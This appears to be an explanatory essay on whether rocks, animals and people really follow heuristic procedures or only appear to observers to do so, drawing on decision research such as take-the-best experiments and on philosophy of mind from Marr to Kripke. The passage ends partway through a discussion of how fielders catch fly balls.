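# Do Systems Really Use Heuristics, or Do Observers Say So? Rocks, Animals and Genuine Reasoning

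## The question and the terms it needs

People often explain what a thing does by saying that it follows a rule or pursues a goal. For example, they say that a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees, or that a chess player looks for a safe square for the king. Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are true of what happens inside the thing or are only a convenient way for an observer to describe it.

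A rock and a rabbit are on the same hillside. The rock comes loose, rolls, and stops in a hollow, the lowest point nearby. The rabbit crosses the slope towards some grass at the bottom and goes round the steep parts. An onlooker could say that both found the easy way down. Most people will feel that this is truer of the rabbit, but it is hard to say why. Being alive does not seem to be enough, since a rabbit that slips and tumbles down the slope moves just as the rock does. The path does not distinguish them either, because a rock could by luck take the same route as the rabbit. If there is a difference, it must lie in what produces the path or in the person describing it.

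### States, functions and procedures

The *state* of a physical system at a given moment is everything about it that affects what it does next. For the rock, this means its position, speed, direction and spin. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states a system passes through over time. Every physical thing has one, even a wall that only warms in the sun. A trajectory alone doesn't settle whether a system really uses a heuristic. A complete record of the rock's trajectory would contain no entry for "looking for a way down", and neither would a complete record of the rabbit's, even one that covered every nerve cell.

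A *function*, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with an output. On the hillside, one function pairs every starting point with the hollow where a rock released there comes to rest. A blindfolded hiker could produce nearly the same pairings by feeling the ground in each direction with one foot, stepping to wherever it falls most steeply, and stopping when it rises on every side. This routine is a *procedure*, a particular step-by-step way of getting from inputs to outputs. Nothing in the rock obviously corresponds to the hiker's feeling and comparing. The rock accelerates because gravity and the ground push on it. The pairings would differ in places, since a rock with enough speed rolls through a shallow dip where the hiker would stop.

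Different procedures can compute the same function. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle describes a machine that computes six times eight by adding six to itself seven times. Another machine might look the answer up in a stored table, and someone who saw only the answers could not tell the two machines apart.

The vision scientist David Marr gave this distinction its best-known form, as three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device. The level of *computational theory* concerns what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds, and addition suits a shop because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the bill, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition.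 The level of *representation and algorithm* concerns how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes with them, for instance adding decimal digits from the right with a carry. The level of *implementation* concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as wheels or transistors. A child with a pencil may use the register's algorithm without any of its hardware. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so many algorithms remain possible even when we know what a system computes. Procedures belong to the middle level. Nobody doubts that a cash register has this level, because an engineer designed its procedure, but whether a rabbit or a rock has one is in dispute.

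### What "heuristic" means

People who study animals and people who study human judgment would both call "head for the gentlest slope" a heuristic. They would mean somewhat different things, because the word has a history in three research traditions.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the term "heuristic" in describing how people solve problems too large to work through completely, such as chess or a medical diagnosis. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon describes problem solving as a very selective search through an often immense space of possibilities, in which heuristics, or rules of thumb, steer the search towards promising regions. The searcher stops at the first option that meets some level of aspiration, a rule Simon called *satisficing*. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that matches it. Aspirations rise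 when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.

Simon was arguing against a way of explaining choice that didn't need to describe procedures. He called behaviour *substantively rational* when it is appropriate to given goals under given conditions. He pointed out that on this definition, once the goals are given, the environment completely determines the rational behaviour, so the explanation can leave out how the person thinks. This no longer holds when people use heuristics, because two people with the same goal in the same situation may search differently and make different choices. To say that someone uses a heuristic in Simon's sense is therefore to make a claim about the process by which they choose.

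The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman use "heuristic" to mean a shortcut in judgment. In *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974), they argue that people reduce the hard task of estimating probabilities to simpler operations, which are usually helpful but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. They compare this with judging an object's distance by how sharp it looks. Nearer objects do look sharper, so the rule has some validity, but people who rely on it in haze overestimate distances.

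In one of their experiments, subjects read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer and not a lawyer. Some subjects were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others that they came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is an engineer equal the odds in the group multiplied by how strongly the sketch favours "engineer". Everybody read the same sketches, so the odds in the two conditions should have differed by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, but the subjects gave practically the same answers in both. When they had no sketch, they used the proportions correctly and answered 0.7 or 0.3. When they read a sketch written to be worthless as evidence, about a man whose colleagues liked him, they answered 0.5 in both conditions. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people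 were judging by how closely the sketch resembled their stereotype of an engineer or a lawyer, a heuristic they call *representativeness*.

The errors are evidence about how the subjects reached their answers. Someone applying Bayes' rule and someone matching sketches to stereotypes would give different answers in this experiment, and the subjects' answers fit the matching. The experiment does not show which features people compare or in what order.

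The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues kept the idea of a shortcut but dropped the presumption that it reduces accuracy. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) define heuristics as "efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information". They think it has to be found out case by case whether such a process does worse than a full calculation. Because the definition does not require awareness, it can apply to very simple animals and to organisms that are not animals. *Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) begins with the bacterium *E. coli*, which can swim straight ahead ("run") or change course at random ("tumble"), and which tumbles less when its sensors detect a rising concentration of food. Gigerenzer calls this the earliest form of decision-making.

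His example of the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* involves more steps. When a colony loses its nest, scouts look for a crack in the rock with enough floor space for the whole colony. A scout wanders irregularly over the floor of a candidate site for up to two minutes, leaving a scent trail. It leaves, returns, wanders again, and registers how often it crosses its own trail. If the two walks have lengths *L* and *M* and the floor has area *A*, the expected number of crossings is about 2*LM*/π*A*. For walks of fixed length, more crossings mean a smaller floor, and halving the area should double the count. Gigerenzer reports that ants were measured making 1.96 times as many crossings on a floor half the required size. This method gives the ant a usable estimate of the site's area without taking its shape into account.

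The three traditions share enough for a working definition of a heuristic as a procedure that ignores part of the available information and usually gives a good enough result. So only something with a procedure can have a heuristic. It must also take in some information and act on it, because otherwise it doesn't ignore the rest in any sense relevant to psychology. There is a plausible account of what information the ant takes in. It is hard to see what information the rolling rock takes in, unless being pushed counts, so the rock may ignore the deeper valley behind the next ridge only in a looser sense.

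### Money and mass

Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, supplies the usual terms for distinguishing descriptions that report something in a system from those that report something about the describer. A feature is *observer-independent* if a thing has it regardless of what anyone thinks, as a rock has mass. It is *observer-relative* if a thing has it only because people use, treat or interpret the thing in a certain way, as a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill. Chemical analysis of the paper would not reveal that it is money. Searle's rough test is whether the fact could have obtained if there had never been any conscious agents. By this test, gravity between the earth and the moon is observer-independent and money is observer-relative.

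Observer-relative facts can still be objective, since a person who denies that the note is worth twenty dollars is mistaken. The test goes wrong for minds. Beliefs about money could not exist without conscious agents, yet Searle counts them as observer-independent, because I can believe that the note is money whether or not anybody thinks I believe it. Likewise, if the rabbit has something like a preference for gentle ground, then on Searle's account it has that preference even if nobody is watching.

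Purposes are more contentious. Searle accepts that the heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks, but he regards the claim that the heart is *for* pumping blood as observer-relative. Talk of functions brings in a standard of success, and he thinks that standard comes from us because we value survival. The philosopher John Preston disagrees in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, where he counts such biological functions as belonging to the organ itself. The same disagreement arises on the hillside. The rock's loss of height is a plain physical fact, but "it managed to get down" adds that getting down was the thing to achieve, and we have to explain where that standard came from. Few people would look for it in the rock, but whether the rabbit's hunger supplies one is a serious question.

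Preston also objects to the word "observer". He argues that whether a computer chip is adding depends on a designer having assigned one range of voltages to 0 and another to 1, not on whether anyone is looking at it. He compares this with currency, where a central bank once gave certain pieces of paper their value. Two states could in principle give the same design of note different values, one dollar here and five pounds there, but once they have done so, the note has a definite value in each country. The correction is a good one, and it makes the problem of animals clearer, because nobody ever assigned meanings to the states of a rabbit's brain. Either brains don't have procedures in the sense that computers do, or a thing can have a procedure that nobody assigned to it.

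### Three questions that are easy to run together

The question has three parts: whether the system follows a procedure at all, which procedure it follows, and whether following it amounts to reasoning. Each part needs its own evidence, but in practice people treat an answer to one as an answer to the next. For example, someone finds that "it avoids steep ground" predicts a rabbit's movements well, concludes that the rabbit checks the steepness of the ground, and then credits it with weighing up its routes.

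Whether a system follows a procedure is a separate question from whether it reasons. A pocket calculator follows a procedure if any machine does, and its makers can say exactly which one, but hardly anyone would call the result reasoning. With the ants, it is less clear which procedure they follow. The experiments are good evidence that scouts use crossings of their own trail, but a scout might count the crossings or respond to how frequently they occur. Over walks of equal length, either method would lead it to the same nest.

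Even an exact formula can leave the question open. In economics, Simon and John Muth drew opposite lessons from the same equation about how decision makers decide. With two other colleagues, they worked out a rule for how much a factory should produce when demand fluctuates. They assumed that costs were quadratic, which reduced an intractable problem to a linear rule that needed only the expected value of future sales. Simon regarded the rule as a simplification that was good enough for use. Muth took the same special case as a model of fully rational behaviour, and his hypothesis, if correct, would have made the process of deciding irrelevant.

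On whether there is a fact about procedures to be found in the first place, three positions dominate.

Some philosophers think a system follows a procedure only in the sense that an observer interprets it as following one. Searle, for example, holds that a physical state is a step in a computation only because someone assigns it that role. On his view, a brain by itself computes no more than a nail computes how far to go into a board. This makes the procedure observer-relative, as money is.

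Others hold that a system follows a procedure when its inner states cause one another in the way the steps require, even if nobody has ever described the system. In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), Ronald Endicott answers Searle's arguments that the symbols in a machine are less than fully real.

A third group, centered on Daniel Dennett, regards procedures as real patterns that are visible only from a chosen point of view. An observer can choose whether to see the rabbit as trying to get somewhere, but that choice doesn't determine whether the resulting predictions come true.

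## Using a rule and merely fitting it

Someone who wonders whether Milan or Modena has more inhabitants may remember that Milan is a regional capital and Modena isn't, and answer "Milan" on that basis alone. Gigerenzer and the psychologist Daniel Goldstein described this strategy in 1996 and called it *take the best*. It ranks yes-or-no facts about the objects, called *cues*, by their *validity*, which is roughly how often a cue on its own points to the right answer. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* sets out its three parts. A person goes through the cues from the most valid down, stops at the first one that differs between the two objects, and picks the object that has it, ignoring anything else they know about the two.

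The take-the-best heuristic is a *process model*, meant to describe the steps a person actually goes through. An economist might be content with an *as-if model*, which is meant only to predict the choice. The difference is hard to test, because someone who uses every cue can make the same choices as someone who stops at the first useful one.

### Two procedures, one set of choices

Suppose four cues, listed in order of importance, describe each city, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. City A has the values 1, 0, 0, 0 and city B has 0, 1, 1, 1. A person using take the best looks at the first cue, sees that only A has it, and picks A. Another person gives the four cues weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and adds the weights of the cues each city has. A scores 8 and B scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so this person also picks A.

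The same happens with any other pair, because each weight is larger than all the smaller weights together (8 > 4 + 2 + 1, 4 > 2 + 1 and 2 > 1). Cues on which the cities match add the same amount to both totals. At the first cue that differs, one city gains a lead, and the remaining cues cannot close it even if they all favour the other city. The total is the four digits read as a binary number, and take the best is how one compares two binary numbers of equal length, reading from the left until the digits differ. Four cues allow 16 descriptions, and the two procedures agree on all 120 pairs of different descriptions.

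The agreement depends on the weights. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, A scores 4 and B scores 6. Psychologists call these weights *compensatory*, because several lesser cues can together outweigh a more important one, and call weights like 8, 4, 2 and 1 *non-compensatory*. A person's choices can rule out compensatory weights, but can't show whether the person is adding up non-compensatory ones.

One could build each procedure out of wood and brass. In one machine, a ball rolls down a channel past four levers, one for each cue. A lever tilts left if only A has the cue, tilts right if only B has it, and stays level if the cities match. The first tilted lever knocks the ball into the left or right tray. The other machine is a balance. The operator puts weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 grams in the left pan for the cues A has, and weights from an identical set in the right pan for the cues B has. The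 heavier pan sinks.

Someone who saw only the results for the 120 pairs could not tell the machines apart, but timing them would help. The ball takes longest when the first difference comes late, whereas the balance takes longest when the totals are close. For 1, 0, 0, 0 against 0, 1, 1, 1, the ball drops at the first lever, while the balance tips slowly because it has only 8 grams against 7. Altering the weights would help even more. If someone files the 8-gram weights down to 6 grams, the balance picks B for this pair, but the ball machine has no corresponding part to file.

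### Watching people decide

Psychologists can't file down a weight in someone's head, so they have mostly recorded which cues people look up and how long people take.

A person who uses the take-the-best heuristic should stop looking once a cue differs between the options. The psychologists Newell and Shanks tested this in three experiments, reported in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*. People used the heuristic more when information was expensive, when they knew the validities of the cues, and when the cues fully determined the outcome. But a significant share of their behavior was inconsistent with the heuristic, and in particular they often did not follow the stopping rule.

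Lookups are also weaker evidence of strategy than they seem. In *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, participants could open up to six cues without penalty, and they opened 4.7 on average. On the 39 per cent of trials where take the best and a weighted sum favoured different options, 60 per cent of choices went with the weighted sum. The number of cues people opened did not correlate significantly with the strategy their choices fitted (*r* = 0.28, *p* = 0.34). Those figures imply a sample of only about fourteen people, so there may still be a moderate relation. But when there is no penalty for opening a cue, a person may open it out of curiosity and then give it no weight.

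To infer a rule from response times, one first has to know which rule is slower, and the rule that uses fewer cues is not always faster. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, instructed 99 people to use take the best and 107 to use *tallying*, which means counting the cues in favour of each option and choosing the option with more. Everyone compared pairs of countries on seven economic statistics, shown as ticks and crosses in an order that changed on every trial. The take-the-best group needed fewer cues but responded more slowly. Under a two-second deadline they also followed their rule much less well, while the tallying group still followed theirs well. This is probably because people have to search a shuffled list for the most important statistic, but can see at a glance which side has more ticks. When the researchers changed the display to make searching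 easy and counting hard, the result reversed. *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* also reports that speed depended on format. People whose choices fitted take the best were faster overall than people who combined cues, but slower in one of four conditions.

Speed alone therefore doesn't show that someone is using take the best. A better test changes the task in a way that should slow one procedure but not the other. The political scientists Banavar and Bansak (2026) made such a change in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*. In their first experiment, 1,964 American adults chose between two hypothetical immigrants, two Senate candidates or two climate policies, with thirty choices of each kind. The two options differed on every attribute for 960 participants and matched on one to three attributes for the other 1,004.

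A statistical model then assigned each person the strategy that best predicted their choices. Without matching attributes, it assigned take the best to 53.7 per cent of people and a weighted sum to 29.8 per cent. With matching attributes, the figures were 44.6 and 39.9 per cent. The researchers also ran the model on simulated people who added up steep, non-compensatory weights, and it labelled them with high confidence as users of take the best. As with the ball machine and the balance, the choices alone were not enough to distinguish the two strategies.

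The response times gave them more evidence. When the most important attribute is the same for both options, someone using take the best has to move on to the next one. Someone who adds up all the attributes, or who guesses, has the same work to do either way. Response times shifted only in the take-the-best group (*p* < 0.0001), which is how the ball machine would behave. One could object that the model sorted people differently in the two conditions, so the groups contained different kinds of people. Banavar and Bansak answer that movement between groups should have changed the times of at least one other group too. This is reasonable, although a large group can take in a few newcomers without a visible change.

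A heuristic can also mimic weighted averaging. Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, asked 54 people in Paris to choose quickly between job candidates with scores from 1 to 9 on several attributes. With three attributes, the experimenters set the weights at 3, 2 and 1. The choices of about two thirds of the participants fitted a weighted average. But suppose a person picks one attribute at random on each trial, with probability proportional to its weight, and chooses the candidate who scores higher on it. Over many trials, each attribute still affects the choices roughly in proportion to its weight, though the person never averages the scores.

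In simulations with three attributes, this random rule found the better candidate only 73 per cent of the time, while participants were right on 84 per cent of trials overall. A version that skips any attribute with a gap of less than three points reached 83 per cent. Accuracy could not rule out this version for more than half of the people who seemed to be averaging.

Response times can help distinguish averaging all the attributes from looking at one at random. Suppose candidate A leads by 6 points on the most important attribute and trails by 6 and 4 on the others. A's weighted average lead is (3 × 6 − 2 × 6 − 1 × 4) ÷ 6, or one third of a point. In a second pair, A leads by 2, trails by 2 and ties, so the average lead is (3 × 2 − 2 × 2) ÷ 6, also one third. Someone who averages should find the two pairs equally hard, but someone who looks at one random attribute should find the first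 pair easier, because its gaps are larger and any attribute will show a clear winner. In simulations, the random rule produced a correlation of −0.18 between the spread of the gaps and response time. Among participants whose accuracy was consistent with both rules, the average correlations were 0.05, 0.01 and −0.02 for three, four and five attributes. A replication with 63 people in another country also found no sign of the random rule.

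An earlier study by Bergert and Nosofsky had reached the opposite conclusion. Its participants learned from feedback which features made insects poisonous, and their response times fitted a probabilistic version of take the best. Atun and colleagues think the tasks explain the difference. In the insect study, the best cue and the weighted sum never disagreed during training, so people had no reason to learn more than one cue. Numbers in a table, with the weights shown, are much easier to combine. If so, the question of which procedure people use can only be answered for a particular person doing a particular task.

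Some people may not fit either description exactly. In the Paris experiment, participants whose choices followed the take-the-best heuristic were slower and less confident when the lesser attributes favoured the other candidate, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the gap on the main attribute. These participants were evidently registering information that the heuristic ignores, so it predicted their choices but misdescribed part of how they made them.

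### Heuristics as a limit of Bayesian inference

*Bayesian* inference is another procedure that could lie behind the same choices. It starts with a *prior*, a set of expectations about how the world is likely to be, and revises it in the light of data. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, prove that certain Bayesian models turn into tallying and take the best when the prior becomes infinitely strong, even though Bayesian inference seems to be the opposite of a heuristic because it uses all the information.

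Tallying is the easier case. A learner already knows which way each cue points and is estimating how much weight each one deserves. The learner's prior for each weight is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a width of *η*. A small *η* means a firm expectation, which data can hardly change, that all weights are close to zero. As *η* shrinks, the estimated weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the ratios matter when comparing two options, since doubling or halving all the weights changes no choice. In the limit, every cue counts equally, and the learner chooses as someone who tallies would.

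Take the best needs a different prior, which makes the learner disregard correlations between cues. As this prior strengthens, each cue's weight comes to depend only on that cue's own validity. These weights alone do not produce the heuristic. Suppose the four weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and option A wins on the first cue and B on the rest. The outputs are +0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. If the learner follows the largest output, as take the best requires, it chooses A. If it counts the signs, it chooses B by three to one. Adding the outputs also favours B, because the sum is −0.4. The researchers obtained take the best by applying its decision rule to the weights, and a version of tallying by applying a different rule to the same weights.

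Ordinary regression and the heuristics are the two ends of a continuum of models. On all 20 datasets that Parpart and colleagues tried, an intermediate prior predicted best. They conclude that heuristics do well because they resemble strong priors that roughly suit the environment, and that discarding information has no advantage in itself. They add that a heuristic might fit people's behaviour only because it closely approximates a more sophisticated strategy that people actually use.

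At Marr's level of computational theory, the answer to "which one is it?" can be "both", because the proof shows that the heuristic and the Bayesian model with the extreme prior give the same outputs. At the level of algorithms, the proof leaves the question open and adds possible answers. A Bayesian learner can consider every cue and still base its choice on one, while a person using take-the-best never looks at the later cues. Only that person ignores information in the sense that the definition of a heuristic seems to require.

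Some derivations show that two rules are similar without showing that they always give the same output. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) starts from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing uncertainty, and derives a rule with the "structural form" of take the best. The rule goes through cues in order of validity and combines them until the next cue would bring less information than it costs. Take the best stops at the first cue that differs between the options, regardless of the next cue's cost or information. The two rules search cues in the same order but can stop at different cues and choose different options.

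### Fitting and guiding

Philosophers had met the same difficulty in the study of language. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), W. V. Quine imagined two groups of Danish schoolboys learning English, one from an old-fashioned grammar on the Latin model and the other from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars are *extensionally equivalent*, meaning they allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, because both describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Quine reserved the word "guided" for someone who knows the rule and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding them.

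Quine was criticizing Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers have one particular system of rules in mind although they cannot state it. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what would count as evidence for it. Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is real would not help, because linguists themselves have not yet made the question clear. Quine thought that if one grammar really guided the speakers, the difference should show in some observable disposition beyond accepting or rejecting sentences, such as a readiness to transform sentences in some ways and not in others. Otherwise, English speakers obey all the equivalent grammars in the same sense that falling stones obey the law of falling bodies.

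Chomsky replied, in several works including *Rules and Representations* (1980), that linguists are in the same position as other scientists. Any body of data fits more than one theory, yet physicists do not conclude that there is no fact about what goes on inside the sun. Linguists can also use evidence beyond lists of acceptable sentences, such as how children learn. If all children start with the same capacity for language, linguists can even use facts about Japanese to decide between two grammars of English, because the right grammar must be one that a child with that capacity could acquire.

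Philosophers still disagree about whether this answers Quine. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that it does, but argues that the consensus is wrong. King favours Michael Devitt's view that a grammar describes the sentences speakers produce and can be correct without being in anyone's mind. Slezak, in *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, defends Chomsky and regards Devitt's objections as old ones that Chomsky has answered many times. Slezak compares Chomsky's view with Descartes's account of depth perception. Descartes thought that judging distance with two eyes implicitly involves a calculation like the one surveyors make when sighting an object from two places, although the person is aware only of how far away the object looks.

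Quine's demand for evidence was fair, and the experiments on choice show that researchers can meet it. Slowing down when attributes match is an observable disposition that can distinguish two procedures that produce the same choices. Quine's test for guidance is less convincing. The boys may be able to recite their grammar long after it has stopped affecting how they speak. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares this kind of knowledge to training wheels, which help a child learn to cycle and then come off. People are also poor at reporting the rules they use. When Banavar and Bansak asked participants how much weight they gave each attribute, the answers lacked the sharp split that appeared in the choices, where many people gave an attribute either a great deal of weight or almost none. Quine himself defined guidance in terms of cause and effect, so the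 test should be whether the rule affects the behaviour.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Jerry Fodor described what that difference could be in *The Language of Thought* (1975), where he contrasts organisms with planets. The planets move as Kepler's laws describe, but no representation of those laws helps cause their motion. Gravity and inertia would move them the same way if nobody had ever formulated the laws. On Fodor's view, an organism that follows a rule contains a representation of the rule, and this representation helps produce what the organism does. The schoolboys, for example, would speak differently, at least while learning, if someone had given them a different book.

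Fodor's test gives the right result for the planets and the rolling rock, but it is too strict for the ball machine. Nothing in that machine represents the instruction "stop at the first cue that differs"; it stops there because the ball leaves the channel. Even so, unlike the balance, it checks the cues one at a time and in order. The test would group both machines with the planets and miss this difference, which we could detect with a stopwatch.

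Fodor later relaxed the requirement. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he says that a system's program may be built in as long as the system explicitly represents the data the program works on. The ball machine meets this condition because the tilt of each lever stands for a fact about the two cities. The rolling rock does not seem to, since none of its parts stands for the slope ahead. On the relaxed view, a system uses a procedure when its states stand for the right things and cause one another in the right order, whether or not the instructions are written anywhere. Hilary Putnam's argument about rocks challenges the idea that there is a single fact about which states cause one another in the right order.

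Some rules have to work without being written down. Gilbert Ryle explained why in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), when he attacked the view that acting intelligently means first consulting rules or working out what to do. A person can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of consulting, nobody could ever begin. Someone with "take the best" written on a card still has to apply the rule correctly, and a second card explaining how would raise the same problem. Lewis Carroll had described a similar regress in logical inference.

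Fodor answered the regress with the example of a computer. A computer may consult a stored program, but its circuits carry out the basic instructions without consulting anything, so the regress stops there. Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, objects that this misses Ryle's point. Ryle was asking what makes an action intelligent, and a person who deliberates may do so from superstition or by a bad calculation. Deliberation has to be good already, so it cannot be what makes behaviour intelligent. If the chain ends in a circuit that is neither clever nor stupid, then, on Tanney's view, a computer is the wrong model for intelligent action. She compares looking for rationality inside the skull to using chemical analysis to find out why a penny can buy something.

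Tanney may be right about intelligence, but her argument does not bear on whether a system follows a procedure. Someone who denies that the ball machine is intelligent can still find out, by watching or altering it, that it checks the cues in order. The regress does show that having a procedure cannot always require having a statement of it, so Fodor had good reason to relax his condition.

### Abilities that come and go together

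If the rule need not be written down, we need another way to tell which rule a system has. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed one in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), using a language with ten names and ten predicates. In this language, "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, while "F" means "is bald" and "G" means "is happy". Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so the language has 100 sentences. For example, "Fa" means that John is bald.

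One theory of this language lists the 100 sentences with their meanings. Another has ten statements about names, ten about predicates, and a principle for combining them. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, just as Quine's grammars allow the same sentences. Evans proposed reading each theory as a claim about what lies behind a speaker's abilities. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes this as treating a theory's basic statements as descriptions of a speaker's dispositions, not as things the speaker believes. The list then corresponds to 100 separate dispositions, and the shorter theory to 20, one for each word. Each of these 20 has a single underlying state that helps explain how the speaker understands all ten sentences containing the word.

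These claims predict different things when a speaker learns or forgets. Suppose an eleventh name enters the language. A speaker with 100 separate dispositions has to learn ten new sentences one by one, but a speaker with a disposition for each word can learn the name from one sentence and immediately understand the other nine. Or suppose a brain injury leaves a speaker unable to understand ten of the original sentences. If the 100 dispositions were independent and equally fragile, the chance that the ten lost sentences would be exactly those containing some one word would be about one in 870 billion. If a single state lies behind each word, we would expect this pattern from damage to one of those states.

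Loss alone is not conclusive. A brain might store 100 separate entries in rows, one row for each name, and an injury might destroy a whole row. The entries in that row would then disappear together, even though none of them had helped to explain the others. Learning is better evidence, because storing separate entries in rows would not supply nine meanings that nobody had taught.

The same test applies to choices between cities. A person could have memorised the right answer for each of the 120 pairs. If they then learn that the first cue is worthless, 28 answers have to change and 8 more become ties, so they would have to relearn all 36. Someone who uses take the best only has to drop that cue, and the 36 answers change together. But the same is true of someone who adds up weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Evans's test can distinguish a procedure from a memorised list, but distinguishing two procedures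 that divide the task into the same parts requires other evidence, such as response times or the effect of slightly reducing one weight.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke presented a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and otherwise it is 5. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. Your earlier additions all fit both rules.

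Pointing out that you learned to add by counting two heaps together doesn't answer the sceptic, who can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Kripke argues that being disposed to say 125 isn't enough either. Your dispositions are finite, but addition covers even numbers too long for you to take in before you die. You are also disposed to make mistakes. If the rule were whatever you are disposed to do, a person who regularly forgets to carry would be following a different rule perfectly. Kripke's general complaint is that a rule determines what you ought to say, which can differ from what you are disposed to say.

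Looking inside the machinery does not remove the doubt. Four yes-or-no cues give only 120 pairs, so one can check every case, but a breakdown can still leave the rule unclear. Suppose the third lever of the ball machine rusts and stays level. Given A with cues 0, 0, 1, 0 and B with cues 0, 0, 0, 1, the machine now picks B, while take the best would pick A. We could say that it is failing to carry out take the best, or that it is correctly carrying out a rule that omits the third cue. An inspection would reveal the rust but not which description is right. The builder's plans may settle the matter for a machine, as Preston's account of computer chips suggests, but a rabbit has no builder. It is still a causal fact that the ball passed the first lever before the second. Kripke's argument casts doubt on claims about what a system should have done more than on claims about what happened in it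 on a particular occasion.

Kripke himself gave up looking for a fact about the individual. On his account, a community accepts people as adding when their answers agree with everyone else's, and talk of meaning plus has its use within that practice. This makes it hard to see how an animal living alone could follow a rule. Defenders of dispositions answer that what a person means depends on what they would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and no mistakes. Kripke replied that nobody knows what people would say with brains that much larger, and that one cannot identify the mistakes without already knowing the rule. David Lewis's work on natural properties suggests another solution. Addition is a more natural function than quus, and other things being equal, words and thoughts refer to the more natural candidate. Paul Boghossian and others accept that facts about meaning do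 not reduce to facts of any other kind, but deny that this makes them unreal.

Ruth Millikan gives the reply that best suits a rabbit in a 1990 paper on the subject that discusses hoverflies. When a male hoverfly sees a female pass, he turns through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye, in order to intercept her. Many males miss. Millikan says that these males fail by a standard of their own, since the mechanism exists today only because their ancestors turned in accordance with this rule and reached their mates. The standard comes from that history and needs no observer, designer or community. A sceptic can object that the ancestors made only finitely many turns, so their successes also fit some rule like quus. Millikan answers that the exception in such a rule does not help explain why any ancestor succeeded.

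## Rule of thumb or internal prediction: experiments on catching and balancing

A male hoverfly chasing a female and a baseball player chasing a high ball both have to intercept a moving target. The player could predict where the ball will land and run there, or could keep adjusting the run to how the ball looks. Psychologists have spent decades trying to find out which method people use.

### The billiard player

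The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of leaving procedures out of an explanation. In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), he argues that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the best paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly by eye, calculates very quickly, and makes the balls travel as the formulas require. Friedman did not think that billiard players do any of this. He trusted the assumption because a player who could not somehow reach the same results would not be an expert. He argued similarly that firms behave as if they had calculated how to maximize their profits, and that the leaves on a tree grow as if each one were seeking as much sunlight as possible.

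The example of the leaves shows that we can accept an as-if model while assuming very little about the system it describes. We could equally say that a rock rolls downhill as if it were seeking the lowest point nearby.

Richard Dawkins applied the idea to catching in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He wrote that someone who throws a ball high and catches it again behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Friedman could have agreed with that, but Dawkins added that something functionally equivalent to the mathematics goes on at a subconscious level. This second claim is about the process, and a successful catch is not enough to support it.

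Gigerenzer often uses this passage to criticize as-if explanations for leaving out how the person makes the catch. He proposes that people use a *gaze heuristic*. They look at the ball, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. Someone who does this can ignore the wind and the ball's speed and spin, and doesn't need to know where the ball will land.

### Three ways to reach the ball

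The oldest theory is that fielders predict where the ball will land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes Saxberg's version, in which the fielder perceives the ball's initial direction, speed and angle and uses them in an internal simulation of its flight. The fielder then runs to the predicted place and waits.

Early in a ball's flight, a fielder has little information about where it will land. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, compare three balls launched at 45 degrees towards a fielder 45 metres away, at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second. The balls land five metres in front of the fielder, at the fielder's feet, and five metres behind, but their paths are almost the same for the first 0.84 seconds. By that time, the fielders in the study had usually started running the right way. Air resistance also makes prediction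 harder, since it can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent.

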